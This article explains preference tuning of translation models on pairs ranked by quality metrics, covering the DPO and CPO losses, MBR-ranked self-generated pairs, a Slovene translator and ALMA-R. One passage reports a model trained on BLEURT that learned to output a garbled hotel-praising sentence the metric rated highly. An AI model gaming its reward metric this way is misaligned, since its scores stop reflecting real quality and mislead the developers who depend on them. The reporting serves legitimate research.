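# Preference tuning of translation models on pairs ranked by quality metrics

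## How a quality metric turns translations into training pairs

Preference tuning trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same request. One answer in each pair is marked as preferred and the other as rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In machine translation, the request is a source sentence and the answers are two translations of it. The marks can come from people or from a quality metric, which is a program that scores translations.

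In the best-known case, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (*Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2024) further trained ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, on about 20,000 pairs ranked by metrics. The resulting model, ALMA-R, matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on scores from such metrics. Their training method, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), modifies the earlier direct preference optimisation (DPO).

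Metrics are useful for building training pairs because human preference labels for translations are scarce, while a program can rank as many translations as a developer generates. But when a metric ranks two translations in the wrong order, the worse one enters the training data as the preferred example.

### From one sentence to one pair

For example, a developer might collect several English translations of the German sentence "Der Zug nach Köln fällt heute wegen eines Streiks aus" ("The train to Cologne is cancelled today because of a strike"). These translations, called the candidate pool, can come from different systems, repeated runs of one model or a human translator. The scores below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

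| | Candidate translation | Fault | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Today's train to Cologne is cancelled because of a strike. | none | 0.93 |
| B | The train to Cologne is cancelled today. | leaves out the strike | 0.81 |
| C | The train to Cologne is delayed today because of a strike. | wrong verb | 0.74 |
| D | The train to Cologne falls out today because of a strike. | word-for-word nonsense | 0.58 |

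The developer now needs a rule for picking two of the four translations. A simple rule is to keep the ones with the highest and lowest scores, so A becomes the chosen translation, D becomes the rejected translation, and B and C drop out. Xu and colleagues did this with three candidates per sentence, averaging the scores of two metrics and discarding the middle candidate.

The resulting preference pair contains the source sentence, the chosen translation and the rejected translation, but not the scores. Standard DPO therefore gives a pair scored 0.93 and 0.58 the same weight as one scored 0.93 and 0.92. "Rejected" means only that a translation scored lower than the chosen one. Xu and colleagues stress that the lowest-scoring candidate in a strong pool may still be a good translation with some small detail missing.

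The developer repeats this for thousands of sentences and then trains the model on the resulting pairs. The metric is not used during training, unlike in online reinforcement learning, where it scores new translations as the model produces them.

### What the metric reads

The oldest quality metrics in common use are lexical, meaning that they count the overlap between a translation and a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main ones. BLEU measures the share of the translation's word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for translations that are too short. chrF does a similar count with character sequences.

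Suppose the reference translation for the Cologne sentence is "The train to Cologne is cancelled today because of a strike." Candidate C, which wrongly announces a delay, shares ten of its eleven words with the reference. Candidate A, which is correct, shares nine of its ten. C also matches the reference better on longer word sequences, so BLEU, which measures overlap, ranks C above A even though C's one wrong word changes the meaning.

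Neural metrics replace the count with a trained network. COMET-22, for instance, converts the source sentence, the translation and the reference translation into vectors and computes a score from all three. Its developers trained it to predict scores that people had given to translations, so it can learn that writing "delayed" for "cancelled" is a serious error and that a change of word order is not.

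Both families need a reference translation, which is a handicap when building preference pairs. A sentence that nobody has translated cannot be included in the data. BLEU also cannot score a model's translation above the human one, because an exact copy of the reference gets the maximum score. A candidate that restores something the human translator left out loses points.

A quality estimation (QE) metric needs only the source sentence and the translation. CometKiwi, one of the most widely used, was trained on the same human scores as COMET-22, according to Lavie and colleagues, but does not use a reference translation. With a QE metric, a developer can rank translations of any text in the source language and score the human translation alongside the other candidates. Evaluation also needs metrics that work without references. WMT (2026), the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, announced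 in the call for its general translation task that many language pairs would have no human reference translation.

A newer option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to score translations. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reprints results from WMT's 2026 comparison of metrics with human ratings. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, without reference translations, reached an average correlation of 0.830, against 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.575 for the 2022 version of CometKiwi. The best-known preference-tuning experiments predate the use of such models and rely on older metrics.

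### The human ratings behind the metrics

A neural metric cannot be more reliable than the ratings it was trained on, and most of those come from WMT. Each year the conference runs shared tasks, which are open competitions on common test data. In the general translation task, teams translate documents they have not seen, and people rate the results. In the evaluation task, metric developers try to predict those ratings. The ratings then become training data for later metrics. WMT (2026) lists rankings from 2008 to 2015, direct assessments from 2016 to 2024, and more detailed error annotations since 2020.

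In direct assessment, a rater reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. This is quick but noisy. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is also a scheme for human raters, despite its name. Trained experts mark every error and assign it a category and a severity. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula, which is minus 5 points for each major error and minus 1 for each minor one. The scale has no lower limit, so long texts tend to score worse than short ones. Annotating a segment with MQM can cost about ten times as much as direct assessment.

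Error Span Annotation (ESA) lies between the two. The rater marks errors as major or minor, without categories, and then gives an overall score from 0 to 100 with the marked errors in view. In one example from Kocmi and colleagues, a German translation turned "chard" into "Schmalz" (lard) and "collards" into plain cabbages, and the rater gave it 17. The team tested ESA on 13 English–German translation systems, one of them a human translator. ESA put 94.9% of the system pairs in the same order as WMT's own MQM ratings, using bilingual speakers and translators instead of MQM experts.

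Even when judgments of whole systems agree, judgments of single translations can differ considerably, and preference pairs consist of single translations. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English–Japanese translations with up to four versions on the screen at once. Two raters who scored the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average, and the difference was smallest when the screen showed three versions. Some of that difference arises because some raters are stricter than others, which would not change the order of two candidates. Even so, a gap of two or three points between a chosen and a rejected translation is small compared with the disagreement among professionals.

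### What supervised fine-tuning leaves out

To train on a pair, the developer needs the probability that the model assigns to each translation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the source sentence and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these values. For a three-token translation with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36. Since products over long sentences become tiny, practitioners add logarithms instead:

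$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, x is the source sentence, y is the translation, and y_t is its token at position t. The three-token example has a log-probability of about −1.02. Values closer to zero mean a more probable translation.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies one target translation y for each source sentence x, and training minimises −log π(y | x), which makes the target more probable.

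Xu and colleagues object to SFT on two grounds. First, it ties the model to the quality of its targets, so a model trained on human translations with omissions learns to omit. A developer can reduce this problem by using the metric's top candidate as the target. The second objection, that SFT never shows the model a translation to avoid, still applies after that change. The probabilities of all possible translations add up to one, so raising candidate A's probability must lower the combined probability of the others, but the loss doesn't determine which ones fall. Candidate D shares most of its words with A, so its probability could well rise too.

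### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO brings in the rejected translation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for human preferences between a model's answers, and the derivation starts from an older statistical model of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

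$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a chance of one half. A reward difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

The other ingredient is the goal of training. A model that chased reward alone could drift into text on which the reward is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model that is usually taken after SFT:

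$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each probability of the reference model by a factor that grows with the reward:

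$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible translation, which is out of reach. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

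The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same source sentence. Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the model under training, π_θ, in the place of the ideal one gives the DPO loss, where y_w is the chosen translation and y_l the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

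The expression inside σ, called the margin, measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen translation and away from the rejected one since training began. Each training step pushes log π_θ(y_w | x) up and log π_θ(y_l | x) down, with more force on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Both pushes act on the same network weights, so reducing the probability of the rejected translation can also lower that of the chosen one.

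The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference model, so a smaller β permits larger changes. According to the exact solution, a reward difference of 1 between two translations should shift the difference in their log-probabilities by 1/β. At β = 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used, the shift is 10, which changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. At β = 0.5, the shift is 2, and the ratio changes by a factor of about seven.

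The Bradley–Terry model assumes noisy judges who pick the better answer most of the time. This fits metrics badly, because a metric with fixed weights always ranks the same two candidates in the same order. For such a pair taken by itself, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it. How far the model moves then depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data as well as on β.

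In the original recipe, Rafailov and colleagues assumed that both answers came from the reference model. Candidate pools for translation often include text by other systems or by people, to which the reference model may assign low probability. For data from other sources, they advised running SFT on the chosen answers first and using the resulting model as the reference.

Other researchers have since developed Direct Quality Optimization, a variant of DPO that uses a QE metric in place of human judges (*Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*). They tuned a multilingual model on some of its languages, and both metrics and human evaluation showed improvements in all the languages it supports. Part of what the model learned was evidently not specific to the languages in the pairs.

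### One pair in numbers

This example uses candidates A and D again, with invented log-probabilities and β = 0.1. Training starts from the reference model, so the margin is initially zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The table also shows two states the model might reach later.

| | log-probability of A (chosen) | log-probability of D (rejected) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −14 | −11 | 0 | 0.693 |
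| Later, outcome 1 | −12 | −15 | 0.6 | 0.437 |
| Later, outcome 2 | −16 | −19 | 0.6 | 0.437 |

At the start, the model assigns the nonsensical D about 20 times the probability of the correct A. In outcome 1, the log-probability of A has risen by 2 and that of D has fallen by 4, so A is now about 20 times as probable as D. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6, σ(0.6) is 0.646, and the loss is −log(0.646) = 0.437. With β = 0.5, the same changes would give a margin of 3 and a loss of only 0.049, leaving little pressure for further change.

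In outcome 2, the log-probabilities of both translations fall, A's by 2 and D's by 8. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, which is again 6, so the loss is the same even though the model is about seven times less likely to produce the correct translation than before training. CPO guards against this outcome by adding an SFT term on the chosen translation.

### Two meanings of "reference-free"

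The term "reference-free" describes both metrics that need no reference translation, such as CometKiwi, and preference-tuning losses that need no reference model, such as CPO. The two properties are independent. A developer can rank candidates with a QE metric and train with DPO, which needs a reference model, or rank them with BLEU and train with CPO. ALMA-R is reference-free in both senses because it uses QE metrics and CPO, but its training data still contain human reference translations, as candidates that could become the chosen or rejected translation.

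## DPO on a model's own translations, ranked by agreement

A QE metric can rank translations of a sentence that has no human reference translation. Another method is to compare a model's translations of the sentence with each other and rank them by how closely each resembles the rest. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this second method in *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* to rank a model's translations, then trained the same model with DPO on the resulting pairs, which contained no text by human translators or other systems.

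### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

The ranking comes from minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, an older method of choosing a translation model's output. The model produces a set of complete translations by random sampling, a metric scores each sample against the others, and the one with the highest average score becomes the output. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) describes this as having the model fill in the reference translations. Most systems instead use beam search, which builds a translation token by token, keeps a few of the most probable partial translations at each step and returns the most probable complete one.

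Yang and colleagues used BLEURT, a neural metric whose only inputs are a translation and a reference translation. For a set H of samples, the score of a candidate y is

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{y' \in H} \mathrm{BLEURT}(y, y')$$

where |H| is the number of samples and each y′ takes its turn as the reference translation.

The paper builds on Yang's master's thesis, *Multilingual Models in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), which lists real samples for a Chinese sentence that a human translated as "A rescue helicopter arrived to conduct rescue operations." The table shows three of these samples with invented BLEURT scores. The averages leave out each candidate's comparison with itself, which adds nearly the same amount to every score.

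| | Candidate | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An emergency helicopter arrived to help. | – | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| 2 | One rescue helicopter arrived to carry out rescue. | 0.70 | – | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| 3 | An AH-1Z Super Cobra helicopter landed to provide aid. | 0.55 | 0.45 | – | 0.500 |

Candidate 3 ranks last because the model made up the helicopter type, and no other sample contains it. Random errors tend to differ from sample to sample, so they lower a candidate's agreement with the other samples.

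Candidate 1 ranks first here, as it did in Yang's experiment. Yet Yang points out that "help" is not the same as "rescue", and candidate 2 had the highest BLEURT score against the human translation. A fourth sample, "An emergency helicopter arrived to assist", nearly duplicates candidate 1 and so raises candidate 1's average. Ranking by agreement therefore doesn't penalize an error that most samples share.

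Larger sets reduce such mistakes but don't eliminate them. Even with 64 samples, the winning translation of a news item about a car crash omitted that it happened near the Berlin Zoo, and said the car had an Estonian driver instead of Estonian plates. On Chinese–English news, Yang measured a BLEURT score (here multiplied by 100) of 62.2 for beam search and 64.9 for MBR decoding with 64 samples. Using the human translation to pick the best of the 64 would have given 68.2.

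The method is also slow because it compares every sample with every other, so 32 samples take about a thousand runs of a neural metric for a single sentence. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) still describes this quadratic growth as a substantial computational burden. Yang and colleagues wanted to do these comparisons only once, while preparing training data, and then translate with ordinary beam search.

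### From a ranked list to pairs

The team used BLOOMZ and BLOOMZ-mt, two multilingual models with 7.1 billion parameters. BLOOMZ-mt had been trained further on translation. The source sentences came from WMT's 2020 test sets, about 2,000 of them for Chinese–English. The model translated each sentence 8, 16 or 32 times, and the team ranked the samples by MBR score. The only human translations in this process were two fixed examples in the prompt.

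Yang and colleagues described four ways of choosing pairs from a ranked list. With eight candidates numbered from best to worst, the schemes work as follows.

| Scheme | Pairs (chosen, rejected) | Pairs per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Best-worst | (1, 8) | 1 |
| Best-middle-worst | (1, 4), (4, 8) | 2 |
| Consecutive | (1, 2), (2, 3), … (7, 8) | 7 |
| Consecutive with a stride of 2 | (1, 3), (3, 5), (5, 7) | 3 |

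Consecutive pairs carry the most information about the ranking, but they also train the model to distinguish between translations of almost equal quality. The stride is meant to avoid the closest pairs.

Adding a stride to consecutive pairs did not help enough to match the simpler schemes. On Chinese–English, training on eight candidates per sentence gave a BLEURT score of 63.9 with best-middle-worst pairs, 63.3 with best-worst pairs and 62.3 with strided consecutive pairs. The strided pairs also came last with 16 and 32 candidates, though never by more than 1.6 points. Plain consecutive pairs did worse still in Yang's thesis, lowering the model's BLEURT score from 59.6 to 57.6 after one pass over the data and to 56.6 after two.

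A likely reason is that many of these pairs were ranked in the wrong order. Yang counted how often the MBR ranking of two translations contradicted their BLEURT scores computed against the human reference. With eight candidates, this happened in 7.4% of best-worst pairs, 31.7% of consecutive pairs with a stride of 2, and 38.7% of plain consecutive pairs. Random ordering would give about 50%. The true error rates may well be higher, because the ranking and the reference scores both use BLEURT, so the check misses any fault that BLEURT does not detect.

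Wrongly ordered pairs cannot be the whole explanation, however. When Yang drew best-worst pairs from 32 candidates, only 1.4% were reversed, yet the trained model scored no better than the untrained one. With eight candidates, the share of reversed pairs was five times as high, but the model gained almost a point. The thesis does not explain why. Its best result, a BLEURT score of 62.2, came from adding the model's beam-search translation to the pool and pairing it with the best and worst samples. This may have helped because the pairs then included the output the model would normally produce.

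### Beam search catches up with MBR decoding

For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues used best-middle-worst pairs, β = 0.7 and a single pass over the data. The table gives BLEURT scores for BLOOMZ-mt on WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022.

| | 2021 Chinese–English | 2021 English–Chinese | 2021 German–English | 2022 Chinese–English | 2022 English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, beam search | 60.3 | 59.2 | 54.7 | 60.9 | 59.0 |
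| Before training, MBR with 8 samples | 61.6 | 62.6 | 59.1 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| Before training, MBR with 32 samples | 63.4 | 64.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 66.8 |
| After DPO, beam search | 63.9 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 65.1 | 67.6 |

Newer models have long surpassed BLOOMZ's absolute scores, but the comparison within the table is still informative. After training, one pass of beam search did about as well as MBR decoding with 32 samples did before training, and slightly better on four of the five test sets. Most of the training runs used only eight candidates per sentence, so the model outperformed the rankings it had learned from. Plain BLOOMZ also improved, but stayed up to 2.2 points below its own MBR results.

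Because BLEURT had ranked the training data, the team also reported BLEU as a check. MBR decoding with 32 samples improved BLEURT but lowered BLOOMZ-mt's BLEU on the 2021 Chinese–English set from 16.4 to 14.3. DPO also improved BLEURT, but it raised BLEU from 16.4 to 18.0.

SFT on human translations raised BLEU far more, to 23.5 on the same test set. DPO after SFT added another 0.3 there but cut French–English BLEU from 44.2 to 27.3, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the model generating too much text. Human translations were still useful where they existed, at least as measured by BLEU, which counts overlap with other human translations.

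### The β experiment

Yang and colleagues chose β = 0.7 because of a problem with smaller values, which let the model move further from the reference model (here, the model before training). They varied β on the 2021 Chinese–English set, using strided consecutive pairs from eight candidates.

| β | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.3 | 16.4 |
| 0.1 | 64.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 64.8 | 11.8 |
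| 0.5 | 64.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.7 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| 0.9 | 61.8 | 17.6 |

At β = 0.1, BLEURT rose by more than four points while BLEU fell by 40%. Yang and colleagues noticed that the model tended to repeat itself at such small values of β. BLEURT evidently penalized this repetition too little. BLEU penalizes it heavily, because a phrase that occurs once in the reference translation can be matched only once, and every further copy counts as an error.

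The fall in COMET matters more than the fall in BLEU. BLEU could fall just because the model found good wordings that the human translator had not used. COMET, like BLEURT, is a neural metric trained on human ratings and does not depend on exact word matches. Its fall of almost six points, together with the visibly repetitive output, shows that the translations became worse.

The highest BLEURT score in the table came at β = 0.3, a gain of four and a half points, but the model lost more than a quarter of its BLEU. A developer who looked only at BLEURT would have chosen that setting. At β = 0.7, BLEURT rose by three points and BLEU stayed where it was, which is better evidence of improvement. A small β is also risky because it lets training move the model further from the original. The rankings came from the original model's samples, so they become less informative about the model's translations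 as it changes.

More direct training on a metric had already shown how badly this can end. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had a model generate 12 candidates per sentence, scored them with BLEURT against the human reference translation, trained the model to make the high scorers more likely, and repeated the process. For English–German, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to produce a garbled German sentence praising a hotel's location and staff, which BLEURT rated highly regardless of the reference translation. Two nearly identical versions of it made up over a third of the output on a test set of 3,003 sentences. When the same team trained models to translate into English, the other metrics held steady, so the weakness depended on the language as well as the metric.

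A high β is one safeguard. Yan and colleagues tried two others, combining several metrics and adding an ordinary SFT loss, and both made training more robust. Yang's thesis arrived at a similar addition for a different reason. Under plain DPO, the probabilities of the rejected translations fell as intended, but those of the chosen translations fell as well. Yang therefore added a term that grows when the chosen translation y_w becomes less probable than it was under the reference model:

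$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \gamma \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

With the weight γ at 0.01, the term raised BLEURT after one pass from 60.5 to 61.1 and BLEU from 15.6 to 16.3. It also reduced the loss in quality from a second pass, after which BLEURT fell to 58.5 with plain DPO but only to 59.9 with the combined loss. The SFT term in CPO serves the same purpose.

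### A Slovene translator trained on two models' output

Researchers at the University of Ljubljana later needed an open model that could translate large amounts of English text into Slovene to produce training data for Slovene language models. Their own GaMS-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model adapted to Slovene, translated reasonably well but sometimes answered in the wrong language or stopped partway through an article. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) used DPO to try to correct these faults.

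Each English article received two translations, one from GaMS and one from EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, a multilingual model. The sources were about 67,000 Wikipedia articles and a smaller collection of news. Simple programs sorted out the obvious failures first:

- If one translation was in Slovene and the other was not, the Slovene one became the chosen translation. These pairs made up 22% of the final data.
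- If one was complete and the other had less than half as many characters as the source, the complete one won (3%).
- To discourage openings such as "Slovenski prevod:" ("Slovene translation:"), the team put one in front of a good translation and used the result as the rejected side (20%).

The other 55% of the pairs came from ranking the remaining translations with CometKiwi. The team regarded score differences of 0.05 or less as noise and kept only pairs with larger ones. This threshold excludes the near-ties that can occur when pairing translations next to each other in a ranking. About 35,000 of the 107,000 pairs remained.

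Training took seven hours on 16 GPUs. The team used β = 0.1, the setting at which BLOOMZ had begun to repeat itself, but reported no such repetition. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. For example, nearly half of the Slovene pairs contrast a usable translation with an obvious failure, and the team updated only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation), whereas Yang's thesis describes training all of the model's weights.

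The clearest result is a drop in obvious failures. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the share of translations that were in the wrong language or cut short fell from 13% to 0.8%, below EuroLLM's 1.4%. These errors are easy to verify without a quality metric, so the improvement does not depend on CometKiwi being right.

The evidence that translations improved beyond that is weaker. On articles that every model had translated without an obvious failure, the average CometKiwi score rose from 0.698 to 0.735, against 0.695 for EuroLLM. But CometKiwi had also ranked the training pairs. On SloBench, a public benchmark with hidden human translations, BLEU rose only from 32.1 to 32.5, and EuroLLM stayed ahead with 32.7. Vajda and colleagues suggest that SloBench shows less improvement because it tests single sentences, on which GaMS already made fewer gross errors. That may be so, but the CometKiwi comparison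 also excluded articles with gross errors, and the gain there was still large. Some of that gain could come from fitting the model to CometKiwi. The study also didn't train a comparison model by SFT on the chosen translations alone, which might have fixed the wrong-language answers just as well.

*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) reports that the Ljubljana group has since used a later version, GaMS-9B-SFT-DPO-Translator, as intended, to translate Wikipedia for training a new Slovene model. In the paper's evaluation, it scored 0.708 on CometKiwi, close to the 0.718 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. It still damaged the formatting in 18% of the test documents, compared with 4% for Gemini. None of the 2025 filters had checked formatting marks inside a text.

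## ALMA-R: ranking human translations against model translations

Unlike the BLOOMZ and Slovene pairs, each candidate pool for ALMA-R included a human translation, along with two by models. Xu and colleagues ranked all three with QE metrics. They suspected that the human translations used to train the original ALMA were limiting its performance.

ALMA started as LLaMA-2, a general-purpose language model that Meta had trained mostly on English. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, first trained it further on ordinary text in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English, using 12 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter version. They then used SFT on only 58,000 translated sentences. More would probably not have helped. When they trained the smaller LLaMA-2 directly on English–Russian pairs, its COMET score peaked at 10,000 to 100,000 pairs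 and fell with millions. Better data did help the smaller ALMA, whose average COMET score when translating from English was 84.0 after SFT on filtered training data and 86.5 after SFT on carefully made human translations from old WMT test sets and the FLORES-200 collection. ALMA-R began from the best version, ALMA-13B-LoRA.

### Testing the FLORES-200 translations

FLORES-200 contains 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, the children's books of Wikijunior and the travel guide Wikivoyage. Professionals translated them into more than 200 languages and independent reviewers checked the results, according to *No Language Left Behind* (2022). *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version, which included a language only if its translations scored at least 90 out of 100 for quality, so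 some errors could remain. The most common error reviewers found was mistranslation.

Xu and colleagues had ALMA-13B-LoRA and GPT-4 translate 2,009 sentences between English and ALMA's five other languages, in both directions. They scored the results and the reference translations with two QE metrics of about 10 billion parameters each: KIWI-XXL, a large version of CometKiwi, and XCOMET, used without a reference for comparison. The table gives average scores out of 100 and the share of sentences on which a model's translation scored higher than the reference.

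| | KIWI-XXL score | XCOMET score | Model higher on KIWI-XXL | Model higher on XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Into English** | | | | |
| Reference translation | 85.31 | 88.82 | – | – |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 88.33 | 92.68 | 73.24% | 60.17% |
| GPT-4 | 89.21 | 94.66 | 79.43% | 54.25% |
| **Out of English** | | | | |
| Reference translation | 87.85 | 94.42 | – | – |
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 85.62 | 93.07 | 42.15% | 35.46% |
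| GPT-4 | 87.30 | 94.21 | 49.13% | 38.09% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that human translations are often worse than those of strong models. The results for translation into English are weak evidence for this, because every FLORES sentence was originally English. In the Chinese–English test, the Chinese "source" is a translator's work and the "reference translation" is the original English text. If the translator added, dropped or misunderstood something, the English original no longer matches the Chinese and loses points. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the non-English sources are translations, but they expected the effect to be marginal for languages with little training data, where systems still made severe mistakes. However, four of ALMA's five languages have plenty of training data.

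Only the results for translation from English compare human translations with model translations. In those results, the human translations averaged higher on both metrics, although GPT-4 came within 0.6 points. Some of the difference between the two directions may also be because the models write better English than Czech or Icelandic.

### The Martelly sentence

Xu and colleagues give "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a flawed reference translation. The Chinese source says that Martelly has made it onto Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) for the fifth time in four years. They fault the reference for giving only the abbreviation. Both models spelled out the council's name, and GPT-4 also kept "Haiti's".

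But that English sentence is the original. In the list of FLORES sentences in *Fingerspelling within Sign Language Translation* (2024), the sentence before it introduces the "Provisional Electoral Council (CEP)". Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, not a member of the council. VOA, the US broadcaster, reported the swearing-in of a nine-member council while he was ruling by decree, and CEPR's *A Look at the New Provisional Electoral Council* describes a series of such councils since he took office in 2011. "Martelly's fifth CEP" therefore means the fifth council formed under him. The Chinese translator misread the phrase, and both models translated the mistake accurately.

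A QE metric that scores the models' versions higher is working correctly, since they match the Chinese sentence better. Comparing translations with the Chinese is also right for training. A model that receives only the Chinese should translate what is there, and SFT on the English original would teach it to leave out the council's name. Because the English sentence is the original, the example doesn't show a human translator writing worse English than a machine.

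Even for translation out of English, the test relies on two metrics and no human raters. For translation into English, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET differ by 13 percentage points on how often ALMA beat the reference. Agreement between them is not independent confirmation, because both belong to the COMET family and had similar training. If both overrate a style typical of machine translation, the models win more often than they should.

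ALMA had also been trained on FLORES sentences during SFT, so the test material was not new to it. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly such exposure can affect results. BLOOMZ, which was trained on FLORES, reproduced memorised Tamil sentences even from paraphrased sources, but scored close to zero BLEU on other English–Tamil test sets. ALMA's exposure was much lighter, at most two passes with updates to 0.1% of its weights, and its translation of the Martelly sentence is clearly not a copy. Any memorisation would probably have made its output more like the reference translations, which would hide differences in quality rather than create them.

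### Building the pairs

Xu and colleagues built the training data from the same 2,009 sentences and the same three translations of each. For each sentence, they paired the translations with the highest and lowest average of the KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores, which gave about 2,000 pairs for each of the ten translation directions.

Averaging lets a large score difference on one metric outweigh a smaller, opposite difference on the other. If KIWI-XXL scores two translations 90 and 86 while XCOMET scores them 90 and 97, the averages are 90 and 91.5, so the second ranks higher even though KIWI-XXL scored it lower.

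Xu and colleagues list where the translations in the pairs came from, combining both directions for each language.

| Language paired with English | ALMA | GPT-4 | Reference translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Czech | 32% | 41% | 27% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Chinese | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Russian | 31% | 44% | 25% |

The paper does not specify whether the figures cover only the chosen translations or both sides of each pair. They more likely cover only the chosen ones. Reference translations had the lowest average scores into English, so they must often have been rejected, and counting those cases should have given them a larger share. On this reading, people wrote between a sixth and just over a quarter of the chosen translations, and ALMA produced nearly half of them for German and Chinese. A good part of the training therefore reinforced translations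 that ALMA could already produce.

### Adding human judgments

The final training set also included some pairs ranked by people. The paper's main text gives their number as 1,000, but the appendix describes about 2,100 English sentences from Wikipedia, half translated into German and half into Chinese. Evaluators compared a Google Translate version of each sentence with one by GPT-4. For German, they preferred GPT-4 435 times and Google 418 times, with 203 ties. For Chinese, the figures were 412, 362 and 282. Without the ties, about 1,600 pairs remained.

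These pairs made almost no difference. Adding them changed the average KIWI-XXL score from 85.75 to 85.74 for translation out of English and from 82.55 to 82.43 for translation into English. The largest gain was in English–Chinese, where XCOMET rose from 91.59 to 92.03, while English–German scores fell slightly.

Xu and colleagues blame the many ties and possible bias among the evaluators, who sometimes preferred Google's version when the researchers thought GPT-4's was better. The result may also be due to the small number of human-ranked pairs, which made up less than a tenth of the data, and to the test, which used the same kind of metric that had ranked the other pairs. If people value something that these metrics don't measure, a model that learned it would not score higher on this test. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether human rankings are worth collecting.

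### Changing the metric or the pool

Xu and colleagues then varied the data while keeping CPO as the training method. In one experiment, they ranked the candidates with a single metric instead of the average of two.

| Metric used for ranking | KIWI-XXL, into English | XCOMET, into English | KIWI-XXL, out of English | XCOMET, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA before CPO) | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
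| KIWI-XXL | 82.59 | 88.82 | 85.87 | 93.97 |
| XCOMET | 82.33 | 89.17 | 85.43 | 94.09 |
| Both | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

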